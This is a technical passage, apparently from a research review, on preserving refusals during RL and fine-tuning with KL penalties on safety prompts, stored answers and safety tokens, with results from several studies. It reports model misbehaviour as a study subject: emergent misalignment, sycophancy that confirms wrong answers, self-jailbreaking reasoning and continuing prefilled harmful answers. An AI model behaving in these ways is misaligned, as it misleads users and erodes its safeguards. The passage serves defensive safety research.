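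Hounie and colleagues tested the method on refusals, but their experiment differs from the anchor design. They used SFT, not RL, to add refusals to a Llama-7B model that followed instructions but refused none of the harmful test prompts. The training objective kept KL from this model low on harmless instructions, while the constraints required a refusal to be likely on each harmful prompt and unlikely on each harmless one. The harmful prompts covered violence, financial crime and privacy violations.

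They compared pointwise constraints with a constraint on the average, which has a single multiplier for all prompts, and with other methods. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to harmless instructions over the starting model's, with a correction for length:

| Method | Refusals of harmful prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 50.0% |
| Average constraint, loosest | 39.7% | 49.6% |
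| Average constraint, intermediate | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| Average constraint, strictest | 100% | 41.2% |
| Pointwise constraints | 99.8% | 45.0% |

At almost the same refusal rate, pointwise constraints lowered the win rate by 5 points and the average constraint lowered it by nearly 9. The pointwise model also had much smaller violations among the worst 5% of test examples, 0.09 compared with 0.31 for the average constraint and 0.32 for a fixed penalty.

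The reason for the difference in win rate is less certain. Hounie and colleagues attribute it to a much larger KL from the starting model under the average constraint, but they report that KL as 5 in one table and 0.17 in another, and the second figure is close to the 0.15 for pointwise constraints. The refusal measure is also crude, since it only checks whether a response begins with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". However, a separate classifier rated about 96% of both models' answers to another set of prompts as harmless, which supports the high refusal rates.

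Satisfying the constraints in training does not guarantee the same behaviour on new prompts. In earlier attempts with a different safety dataset, pointwise constraints changed the model's responses to the training prompts but hardly affected those to test prompts. An anchor set could fail in the same way if the model satisfies every limit but its refusals weaken on requests outside the set.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue against constraining each example, because training would then focus on the worst violation and become brittle. They instead penalise the average safety cost only when it exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the penalty weight is at least the maximum reward divided by a chosen margin, the average at the optimum exceeds the threshold by at most that margin. With a maximum reward of 1 and a margin of 0.01 nats, an anchor loss of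 this kind would need a weight of at least 100 for the guarantee to hold. The guarantee would cover only the average, so behaviour on a single prompt could still collapse.

Hounie and colleagues partly address the worry about brittleness with a relaxed version that lets the trainer loosen the limit for difficult examples in exchange for a penalty. In the refusal experiment, however, the strictest relaxed version refused only 73.0% of harmful prompts and had a win rate of 46.8%.

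Noise would also be a problem in RL. If the anchor set has 1,000 prompts and each step samples 16, the trainer sees each prompt about once every 62 steps and estimates its KL from a single response. A multiplier could react to an unlucky sample or miss a fast decline. A smaller anchor set or several responses per prompt would help.

### Compute costs

For ordinary chat models, safety prompts are cheap because refusals are short. *DAPO* uses 512 prompts per step and 16 rollouts for each. If mathematics solutions have 3,000 tokens and refusals have 50, the three designs add roughly this much work per step:

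| Design | Safety rollouts | Tokens generated | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward, 5% of prompts | 416 | 21,000 | 0 |
| Safety reward, 5% of prompts | 416 | 21,000 | 416 |
| Separate KL loss, 64 added prompts | 64 | 3,200 | 0 |

The mathematics rollouts contain more than 23 million tokens, so even 21,000 more would add less than 0.1%. If a reasoning model writes 1,000 tokens before it refuses, the first two designs would add about 2% and the separate loss about 0.3%. Harmless prompts for a helpfulness reward would add more, because the model answers them in full. Dynamic sampling also adds the rollouts of any safety prompts that the filter discards.

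The main extra requirement of a safety reward is the judge. For the other two designs, it is the reference policy, if the recipe would otherwise have dropped it. A 7-billion-parameter reference policy takes about 14 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16-bit precision. With a separate loss and β = 0 on mathematics, it processes only the 64 safety responses, not thousands of long solutions. Comparing full distributions takes about 30 megabytes per model for a 50-token refusal and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

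Pointwise constraints add little training time, since each prompt needs only one extra number. In Hounie and colleagues' experiment on ranking search results, an epoch took about 910 seconds with pointwise constraints and 939 seconds with an average constraint, a difference well within the variation between runs.

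## How can KL on safety prompts be estimated from stored responses?

The anchor loss in the previous section requires the trained model to generate new responses to safety prompts at every step. A team can instead have the reference policy answer the prompts once, before training, and store the answers. The trained model can then compute the probability of every token in a stored answer in parallel, with a single forward pass. Generating a 50-token refusal takes 50 sequential passes, and a reasoning model that first generates 1,000 reasoning tokens needs more than 1,000.

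Short refusals take little compute to generate, so reusing stored answers saves the most compute with reasoning models and frequent measurements. People can also check stored answers before the run, and the measurement does not fluctuate with each new sample. If the team records the reference policy's log-probabilities, it doesn't need to keep that model in memory.

The team can use the KL estimate as a monitor or as a training loss. A monitor's value has to be accurate, whereas a loss affects the model only through its gradient. Some formulas work for one purpose and are useless for the other, and some that work on newly sampled responses fail on stored ones.

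### Forward KL comes directly from stored answers

Forward KL is an average over responses from the reference policy, which the team has already stored. For each stored answer y to a safety prompt h, the trainer computes log[reference(y|h) / trained(y|h)], then averages these values. Training does not change the reference policy's probability, so the whole gradient comes from −log trained(y|h), the ordinary SFT loss on y. Lambert derives the general result that forward KL from a data distribution equals the SFT loss minus the entropy of the data, which is constant. Penalising forward KL on stored refusals therefore gives the same gradient as SFT on those refusals.

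Stored answers also avoid the problem described in the previous section, that KL losses on fresh text omit the effect of early tokens on later ones. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports the same omission. The text of a stored answer does not depend on the trained model's weights, so the gradients of the token losses add up to the full gradient of forward KL.

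Training repeatedly on the same stored answers can distort the estimate, because the model may learn their exact wording and give them a higher probability than the reference policy did. The average log-ratio then falls below zero, which true forward KL cannot do. Comparing the two models' full next-token distributions at each position largely prevents this, because that loss is lowest when the distributions match. But storing the distributions for 1,000 short refusals would take about 30 gigabytes, so it may be easier to keep the reference policy loaded. Either way, monitoring should use stored answers that are left out of the loss.

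### When refusals fall from 99% to 60%

Suppose the reference policy refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and the trained model refuses it 60% of the time. Treat all refusals as one outcome and all compliant answers as another. The two divergences are then

forward KL = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.60) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.40) ≈ 0.46 nats

reverse KL = 0.60 · log(0.60/0.99) + 0.40 · log(0.40/0.01) ≈ 1.18 nats

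RL libraries usually estimate KL with one of three formulas, k1, k2 or k3. If q is again the reference policy's probability divided by the trained model's, k1 is −log q, k2 is ½(log q)², and k3, which GRPO uses, is q − 1 − log q. All three are meant for answers newly sampled from the trained model.

The table shows each formula's average result in the example. "Push" is how strongly a gradient step on that loss would raise the log-odds of refusal, so a negative push makes refusals less likely. The correct push is 1.01 for reverse KL and 0.39 for forward KL.

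| Formula | Value, fresh answers | Push, fresh answers | Value, stored answers | Push, stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.18 | 0 | −0.46 | −0.39 |
| k2 | 2.80 | 1.01 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| k3 | 1.18 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Forward log-ratio, log q | −1.18 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| k3 with importance weights | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.01 |

On fresh answers, k1 correctly estimates KL for monitoring but is useless as a loss. Tang and Munos prove that the expected gradient of this loss is zero, so it adds only noise. In their small numerical experiment, the KL it was meant to reduce went up. Shah and colleagues found that k1 losses made training unstable at several values of β for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a similar failure in diffusion language models, which generate text by refining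 many tokens at once. The estimated KL fell far below zero and the gradients kept growing.

Minimising a k1 loss on stored answers trains the model to stop giving the stored refusals, because the loss equals minus the forward KL. A team could make this mistake by passing stored answers to a function written for fresh ones. A negative KL on the dashboard would be a warning sign.

The k2 formula has the opposite strengths on fresh answers. Its gradient is correct, at least for a single choice such as this one, but Yao and colleagues list its value as biased, and here it is more than twice the true reverse KL.

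On fresh answers, k3 has the forward KL gradient that Vojnovic and Yun found in GRPO's penalty. Tang and Munos call this regularising effect incidental because it comes entirely from the q − 1 term, which is included to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by a constant leaves k3's average value unchanged but multiplies its average gradient by the constant.

On stored answers, the average of k3 is the chi-squared divergence minus the forward KL, or 0.63 − 0.46 in the example. It is never negative and is zero when the models agree, so it could serve as a rough warning of drift. When k3 is used as a loss, its gradient points in the right direction but can become very large. If the refusal rate fell to 1%, q would be 99 for a refusal, and the gradient on each stored refusal would be 98 times that of SFT. DeepSeek (2025) warns in its DeepSeek-V3.2 report that k3 gives unbounded weight to tokens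 that have become much less likely than under the reference policy, which makes updates noisy and can destabilise training. The opening tokens of stored refusals fit this description once refusals have weakened.

If a team uses fresh answers, the evidence favours k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Shah and colleagues found that using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, and the Llama model's by 16% and 4%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on RL, says that k3 in the loss "barely regularizes" and recommends k1 in the reward until libraries include a corrected k3. For safety prompts with a constant reward, however, β cancels out when k1 is in the reward, as described in the previous section. A k2 loss avoids this cancellation, and its gradient is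 equivalent to that of k1 in the reward, apart from the effect of early tokens on later ones.

### Reverse KL needs importance weights

To estimate reverse KL from stored answers, the trainer has to correct for another model having written them. It multiplies each answer's contribution by an importance weight, which is the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. In the example, a stored refusal gets a weight of 0.60/0.99 ≈ 0.61 and a stored compliant answer gets 0.40/0.01 = 40.

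DeepSeek uses a correction of this kind in DeepSeek-V3.2. Its rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model, so the trainer multiplies each token's k3 by the ratio of the current probability to the older one. This also corrects the gradient, provided the trainer differentiates the weight w as well. The gradient of w · k3 is then

w · (q − 1 − log q) · ∇log π + w · (1 − q) · ∇log π = −w · log q · ∇log π

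where π is the trained model. The terms with q − 1 cancel, and what remains averages to the gradient of reverse KL, token by token.

The weights give the correct KL on average, but the estimate from any one set of stored answers can be far off because it depends on how many rare compliant answers the set contains. If the team stores 100 answers from the reference policy, there is a 37% chance that none of them is compliant (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). All the weights are then 0.61, and weighted k1 gives −0.30 while weighted k3 gives 0.09. If exactly one answer is compliant, which also happens 37% of the time, the estimate is the correct 1.18. With two, weighted k1 gives 2.65.

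Forward KL is much less sensitive to missing compliant answers. If none of the 100 answers is compliant, its estimate rises from 0.46 to 0.50 and its push towards refusal rises from 0.39 to 0.40, while the push from weighted k3 falls from 1.01 to 0.12. Forward KL is therefore the safer choice for a loss on stored refusals alone.

Weighting is even harder for long responses. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the correct weight for a token is the product of the probability ratios of all tokens up to that point. After 50 tokens, this product would be 11.5 if every ratio were 1.05, and 0.08 if every ratio were 0.95. GRPO and similar algorithms use only the current token's ratio, which reduces variance but introduces bias. DeepSeek's correction does the same, so its gradient for whole responses is also biased.

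A team can also refresh the stored answers during training. If it saves answers from a checkpoint that refuses 90% of the time, a compliant answer has a weight of 4 instead of 40, and the chance that 100 answers include no compliant ones is about 0.003%.

### Mixing stored and fresh answers

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a way to keep the weights small. Each answer in a batch comes from stored data with probability λ and from the current model otherwise. The weight for an answer y is

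w(y) = trained(y) / [(1 − λ) · trained(y) + λ · reference(y)]

The denominator is at least (1 − λ) times the numerator, so the weight cannot exceed 1/(1 − λ). This limit applies to whole responses of any length, and the weighted average still gives the correct reverse KL.

In the example, setting λ = 0.9 makes about 10 in every 100 answers fresh. This reduces the weight of a compliant answer from 40 to 8.2, and the chance that a batch of 100 contains no compliant answers from 37% to 0.7%. With λ = 0.5, no weight can exceed 2.

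Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan designed the mixture for the opposite problem, in which a model has nearly lost an old behaviour. A batch of the model's own answers may then contain no examples of that behaviour, so training gets no signal to restore it. With 10% replay, the chance that a batch of 32 contains no example of the old behaviour is at most 3.4%. Their forgetting results apply to a simple model with two bell-shaped humps, like the simulation by Chen and colleagues, not to language models. They also note that replay does not fix a biased KL formula, so the team still has to choose the right formula.

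For reasoning models, stored responses may contribute little to the estimate. If training has lowered the log-probability of each token by an average of 0.01, a stored 1,000-token response is about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference policy. With λ = 0.9, its weight is almost zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the fresh responses.

### What stored refusals miss

Stored refusals can be used to estimate how likely the trained model still is to refuse in the old way, but not what it writes instead. Suppose two trained models both refuse 60% of the time. When they comply, the first gives vague remarks and the second gives detailed instructions for a weapon. The forward KL estimated from the stored refusals is 0.50 for both models. If the reference policy would give vague remarks 0.9% of the time and detailed instructions 0.1% of the time, the reverse KL estimated from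 fresh answers would be about 1.2 for the first model and 2.1 for the second.

With a reasoning model, stored responses can also miss changes in the reasoning. A stored response might first identify a request as harmful and then refuse, and the trained model may still assign that refusal a high probability given the stored reasoning. When it generates its own reasoning, however, it might write an excuse for helping, as in the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach observed. On the stored response, this change would appear only as a lower probability for the reasoning tokens, which mathematics training could also cause simply by changing the model's style. A monitor based on stored responses could therefore miss a real change or raise a false alarm.

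A team could often measure forward KL on stored answers, and have the model write fresh answers every few hundred steps for a judge to check. The team could also store responses that begin by complying and then refuse, so that the measurement covers some of the contexts that never occur in ordinary refusals.

### The first few tokens

Much of the difference between refusing and complying lies in how a response opens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The paper also reports that KL between aligned models and their pretrained versions, measured along harmful answers, was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

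"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" shows how much the first few tokens of an answer affect whether the rest is harmful. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 16.4% of the time when its answer was started with "I cannot". The aligned chat model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

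Comparing full distributions, as the anchor loss does, therefore helps with the shortage of compliant answers. At the first position, the comparison depends only on the prompt and needs no sampled answer. If the first token settled whether the model refuses, this comparison would give the exact reverse KL of 1.18 in the example, even if every stored answer were a refusal. At the next position, after the stored opening "I", the full distribution shows how likely the trained model is to continue with "can" instead of "cannot". With stored refusals, the comparison therefore covers the first token that departs from the refusal, but not the tokens that would follow it.

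The reference policy may itself often continue a harmful answer once one has begun, in which case a KL penalty on such openings would only preserve the weakness. Qi and colleagues reduced this weakness by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The rate at which the model continued a harmful answer after its first 5 tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. A team that wants this protection would need to add it before freezing the reference policy.

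Qi and colleagues also tested a constraint on early tokens during SFT. It limits how far each token's probability can move from the aligned model's, and is much stronger for the first five tokens than for later ones. They applied it to the fine-tuning data, not to stored safety answers. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time at the start, the results were:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary SFT | Harmful answers, with constraint | Task score, ordinary SFT | Task score, with constraint |
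|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The mathematics row is the closest to domain RL and shows the weakest result. Ordinary SFT on GSM8K barely weakened refusals, so the constraint had little damage to prevent, and it lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. In Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the constraint did not lower the GSM8K score, but the rate of harmful answers was only 2.9% without it.

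A reasoning model's response begins with its reasoning, and the refusal may come much later, so a penalty on the first five tokens could miss the decision about whether to refuse. As reported earlier, the first sentence of a distilled model's reasoning can determine whether it refuses, which suggests extending the penalty to cover at least that sentence.

### Penalties on safety tokens

Two methods from 2026 select particular words instead of positions. Both were developed for SFT and compute their penalty on the fine-tuning data. One is PACT, from *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). It compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its pretrained version on refusals of harmful requests and selects the 50 tokens whose probability increases most from the pretrained to the aligned model. These include "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma.

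A test on the pretrained model supports this choice. Raising the scores of the 50 tokens lowered the rate of successful attacks from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking the tokens raised it to 41.5%. Boosting or blocking random tokens instead changed the rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

During fine-tuning, PACT adds a forward KL over these tokens at every position of the training answers, with more weight on the tokens on which the two models differ most. Because it applies these weights only to the reference policy's side, the loss is not zero when the two models agree, and it can push the trained model to favour the most important safety tokens more than the reference policy does.

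PACT also adjusts the reference policy's predictions. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the reference policy predicts the next token after harmful text, which can weaken its tendency to refuse. PACT therefore mixes in predictions that the reference policy makes from the answer so far, without the prompt. This adjustment is strongest early in the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts one at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data, and measured how often the model gave harmful answers on two benchmarks:

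| Penalty | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| KL over the full vocabulary | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| KL over the 50 safety tokens | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| With token weights added | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| With predictions that ignore the prompt added | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| With the adjustment fading after the early tokens | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Choosing the tokens helped, but the adjustment for harmful text produced the largest gain on both benchmarks. Stored refusals contain no harmful answers, so the adjustment would be much less necessary for an anchor set made of them.

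The results also provide little evidence about runs on harmless data. When the news data contained no harmful examples, the StrongREJECT rate fell from 1.6% before fine-tuning to 1.3% with ordinary SFT and 1.0% with PACT. However, PACT had lower classification accuracy, at 88.6% compared with 90.9% for ordinary SFT.

*Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) uses a simpler penalty called safety token regularization. It penalises the squared change in the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, of "I", "cannot" and "can't", which are tokens taken from typical refusals. In fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, each training step took 581 milliseconds with the penalty and 435 without it.

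Unlike PACT, this method has evidence of a benefit on ordinary data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca's general instructions with the larger of two LoRA sizes, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 31.7% of the time. Penalising changes to "I" alone reduced this to 0.0%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the rate fell from 14.5% to 1.5%. After fine-tuning on common-sense reasoning questions, however, a separate measure of attack success was at most 0.19% even without the penalty. As with GSM8K in Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on reasoning data did little harm to safety.

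It is less clear whether the choice of words matters here. Bach and Tran found that penalising changes to the logits of randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer. They do not know why, but it may be because holding almost any set of logits in place limits how much the whole model changes. Fixing the logit of "I" also does not guarantee that a refusal stays likely, because the logit of a compliant opening such as "Sure" can still rise. A KL over the full vocabulary at the first tokens of stored refusals would detect that change.

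## How well does KL on safety prompts work, compared with training on safety examples?

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) made the most direct comparison, using SFT, and found that a KL penalty on alignment data worked better than adding the same data to the training mix. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) got better overall results from well-chosen examples than from KL, but it computed KL on the training data, not on safety prompts. Neither paper tested refusals of harmful requests. There seems to be no published RL experiment that varies only the KL penalty on safety prompts.

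### KL on about 300 alignment examples

Azarbal and colleagues wanted a model to learn from narrow data without picking up bad behaviour elsewhere. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment. The goal was a model that gave bad advice on medical questions, as a stand-in for learning the task, but behaved well on everything else. To limit the spread, they used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) answers. They compared seven ways of using such data:

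- **Mixing** adds the examples to the training data, sometimes with extra weight.
- **A KL penalty** limits divergence from the original model on the alignment examples.
- **A representation constraint** limits changes in the model's internal activations on those examples.
- **Gradient projection** removes the part of each task update that lies along the gradient of the alignment data.
- **Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)** trains on pairs of better and worse answers alongside the task.
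- **Safe LoRA** projects the weight changes onto directions that separate the aligned model from its pretrained version.
- **O-LoRA** keeps the weight changes for the task and for the alignment data orthogonal to each other.

A judge model scored answers to general questions from 0 to 100. The original model never scored below 80, so the researchers counted anything lower as misaligned. Mixing in the HHH examples at their normal weight slightly reduced alignment. Giving them extra weight improved alignment, but the model learned the task less well. KL and DPO gave the best combinations of alignment and task performance. Safe LoRA did worse, and O-LoRA did so poorly that the researchers left it off their plots. Every method traded some task performance for alignment, although longer training with the KL penalty reduced the trade-off. Results varied little from run to run. Azarbal and colleagues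 also mention an independent experiment on the same medical data that found KL more effective than mixing.

The same loss of task performance may not occur in domain RL. The task here was to give harmful advice, which conflicts with the behaviour the alignment data is meant to preserve. Solving mathematics problems does not conflict with refusing to help build a weapon, so a penalty on safety prompts might reduce task performance less there.

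The second experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on more innocent data, about finding greatest common divisors (GCDs). In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed one and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always correct, so the assistant always agreed. The model improved at GCDs and at modular arithmetic, which was not in the data. It also became sycophantic, confirming wrong answers even to problems it solved correctly when asked directly. It was more sycophantic about mathematics than about capital cities or medical advice.

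In the alignment data for this experiment, an assistant corrected false claims about capital cities. KL and the representation constraint both looked promising, but gradient projection had the best balance of mathematics and honesty. The error bars were wide, even with six training seeds, so the ranking is uncertain. The researchers claim in their summary that a simple KL penalty outperforms more sophisticated methods. That seems too strong, since DPO did about as well in the first experiment and gradient projection did better in the second. The evidence is stronger for KL's advantage over plain mixing in the medical experiment.

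### Is KL just more weight on the same examples?

A commenter on the post was surprised by the gap between KL and mixing. The commenter argued that if the original model had written the alignment answers, a KL penalty on them should amount to increasing their share of the training data. The algebra in the previous section supports this, because forward KL on answers sampled from the reference policy has the same gradient as SFT on those answers.

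Azarbal and colleagues replied that the original model had not written the HHH answers. The difference is visible in the gradient for a single token. For each word in the vocabulary, the gradient with respect to the model's raw score is

SFT: trained(word) − 1 if the dataset's answer uses that word next, otherwise trained(word)

forward KL: trained(word) − reference(word)

Suppose an HHH answer opens with a word that the reference policy would choose only 5% of the time. At the start of training, the model still matches the reference policy, so the KL gradient is zero, but SFT already raises that word's logit with a gradient of magnitude 0.95. The KL gradient becomes nonzero only when training on the task changes the word's probability, and it then pulls the probability back toward 5%.

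If the reference policy had written many answers to this prompt, 5% of them would open with that word. The SFT updates would then cancel out on average at the start of training, as the commenter expected. If the answers come from another source, the updates don't cancel, and giving SFT more weight makes the model imitate that source more closely. A KL penalty on the same text still keeps the model close to its original predictions.

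The HHH answers came from a dataset of preference pairs, and some of the preferred answers were better than the rejected ones but not especially aligned. This could explain why mixing them in made the model slightly worse. The researchers agreed that the experiment was worth repeating with answers from the reference model, to test whether KL has any advantage when the examples are already what the model would write.

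Marek and colleagues' chip-design experiment fits this explanation, since another model's pretraining data reduced forgetting with a KL penalty and increased it without one.

### Narrow data protects mainly nearby topics

In the sycophancy experiment, alignment examples reduced sycophancy on GCD questions only when they were about GCDs rather than more distant subjects. In the medical experiment, mixing in a more diverse safety dataset worked better than mixing in the HHH answers.

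Azarbal and colleagues built a toy model to study this effect. They taught a small Gemma model a rule that assigns a colour to a position and a trigger word. The trigger words came from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. The model applied the rule perfectly to new positions and new words. The researchers then fine-tuned it on positive-emotion words with the colours changed. The model learned the new colours, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero, presumably because it applied the new rule to those categories too.

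Next, they added examples from one other category to the fine-tuning data. With a single trigger word, shown at 20 positions, the model usually recovered the right colours for that word but not for other words in its category. Random strings were an exception, since adding one string restored much of the lost accuracy on unseen strings. With five trigger words, the benefit spread within the category and often to other categories. Accuracy on negative emotions recovered most slowly, and adding them rarely helped other categories.

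Negative emotions are also the category closest in meaning to the one whose rule had changed. If language models behave the same way, refusals of harmful requests that look like mathematics or other technical problems might be the hardest to protect in a mathematics run. But the toy model was only tested with mixing, and a KL penalty on the same trigger words could generalise differently.

### KL on the training data itself

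Kaczér and colleagues looked for defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers of one of four kinds: code with security holes, or bad legal, medical or security advice. Their KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1, compared the trained model with the original on these same answers and used no safety prompts.

Their main alternative was interleaving, which mixes in harmless instructions and good answers from a general dataset, WildGuardMix, equal to 5% of the training data. They either chose these examples at random or ranked them by

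score = (loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + a small constant)

The loss is the average negative log-probability per token of the stored answer. If an answer has a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones, its score is about 0.5. A high score means a misaligned model would be much less likely than the aligned one to write that answer. To keep the test fair, the researchers used misaligned models trained on fields other than the one being tested. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, and including them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. The best version of the method therefore leaves out answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start.

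The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers to general questions:

| Training data | No defence | KL on training data | Random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

All the defences worked well, and KL reduced broad misalignment about tenfold. Each figure comes from one run, so small differences mean little. In a separate table of KL coefficients, the legal run with a coefficient of 0.1 has a rate of 3.0%, not 2.2%.

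KL also stopped the model from learning much of what the data taught. On legal questions, the rate of harmful answers was 22.7% without a defence, 8.7% with KL and 21.7% with selected examples. Nobody wants bad legal advice, but the researchers use this rate to measure whether a defence leaves narrow learning intact. Changing the coefficient did not solve the problem on the legal data:

| KL coefficient | Misaligned answers, general questions | Harmful answers, legal questions |
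|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.03 | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.6% |

Code was easier. With a coefficient of 0.03, broad misalignment fell from 4.0% to 0.5% while the narrow rate stayed at about 50%.

KL's one clear advantage was that the model stayed coherent. At most 2.3% of the model's answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 11% to 15% after training with selected examples. The flawed training data caused most of that incoherence, since 11% to 23% of answers were incoherent without any defence.

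The ranking also changed with model size. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, KL left less broad misalignment than interleaving 5% selected examples on the code, medical and security datasets, but more on the legal dataset. With 20% selected examples, interleaving left less than KL on every dataset except code. The case for interleaving at this size therefore depends on using more examples, or on how much a team values learning the narrow task.

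### When KL blocks learning

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether the defences interfere with learning harmless tasks, using arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning. In the simplest altered version, plus and times trade places, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary SFT reached 30% accuracy on this version and up to 38% on harder ones. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at the untrained model's level of 0% or 1% on all three altered versions. Selected examples did not interfere with learning.

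A penalty towards the original model would plausibly slow this kind of learning, but the formula alone doesn't explain a complete failure. Suppose the original model gives the newly correct token a probability of one in a million. With a coefficient of 0.1, the combined loss for that token is lowest when the trained model gives it about 70% under reverse KL or 90% under forward KL. The penalty might have been stronger in practice because of how the code averages the two losses or because training was short.

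On another unfamiliar task, answering questions in Faroese, adding KL did not lower the score. The model scored 0% before training, 41.6% after SFT and 44.6% after SFT with KL. Perhaps this task conflicts less with the model's earlier training, since a model that can't answer questions in Faroese has no confident wrong answers to correct.

The researchers also ran GRPO on 1,000 grade-school math problems with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Accuracy started at 66.3% and rose to 90.7% with β = 0, 87.7% with β = 0.1 and 78.3% with β = 0.3, but fell to 61.3% with β = 1. When they alternated the RL updates with SFT on WildGuardMix examples, accuracy was 91.3% with 5% added data and 93.7% with 20%. The scores are averages over three seeds on 100 test questions, so a three-point difference is only about three questions.

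This GRPO test measured mathematics accuracy but not safety. It suggests that a team can add safety examples to mathematics RL without lowering that accuracy, but it doesn't show whether those examples protect the model's behaviour on other prompts.

### How the two SFT results fit together

Azarbal and colleagues applied the KL penalty to alignment examples and left the model free to change on the task, which in domain RL corresponds to KL on an anchor set. Kaczér and colleagues penalised drift on the task itself, as do PACT and safety token regularization. This corresponds to the usual penalty on mathematics prompts. The failure on altered arithmetic is therefore a reason to be careful with the usual penalty, but not evidence against an anchor set.

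The tenfold reduction suggests that KL on domain data can protect other behaviour indirectly, although this effect was mostly absent in the earlier comparison of GRPO runs with β = 0.05 and β = 0. But the training data here taught harmful behaviour, and the penalty worked partly by preventing the model from learning it. The penalty can't help in this way when the training data consists of correct mathematics answers, because they contain nothing harmful.

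The studies also used similar numbers of safety examples (5% of 5,400 is 270) but took the answers from different sources, which may explain why plain mixing failed in one and worked in the other. The HHH answers came from a preference dataset with some weak answers, while WildGuardMix covers a wide range of ordinary requests. Azarbal and colleagues also counted any judge score below 80 as misaligned, whereas Kaczér and colleagues required a score below 30 and a reasonably coherent answer, so a slight decline in quality would count only in the first study.

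Kaczér and colleagues also tried a version of interleaving in which the original aligned model wrote the answers. SFT on such answers estimates the gradient of forward KL on those prompts, as derived above, so this version is the closest in their study to a KL penalty on an anchor set. However, the prompts were harmless, and each had only one stored answer.

It worked fairly well. With 5% added data, broad misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model fell by 77% to 94%, depending on the field, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour. (The main results table gives different figures for this method because it seems to use the 20% runs.) In the 32-billion-parameter model, at most 4.3% of answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 5% to 11% for selected examples from WildGuardMix. Answers in the model's own words seem to disturb the model less.

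Neither study compared KL with SFT on the same well-chosen prompts, using answers from the reference policy. If there were many answers and each was used only once, the two methods should behave almost identically. With a few hundred stored answers reused many times, KL's comparison of full distributions could still help, because a model trained with SFT can memorise the wording.

These results may not carry over to refusals. The general questions in both medical experiments were open-ended and mostly harmless, and the best interleaving method filtered refusals out of its data. Guo and colleagues found that harmless examples can even weaken refusals. Protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but a little more training without the penalty brought it back.

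### Replay and KL after reasoning RL

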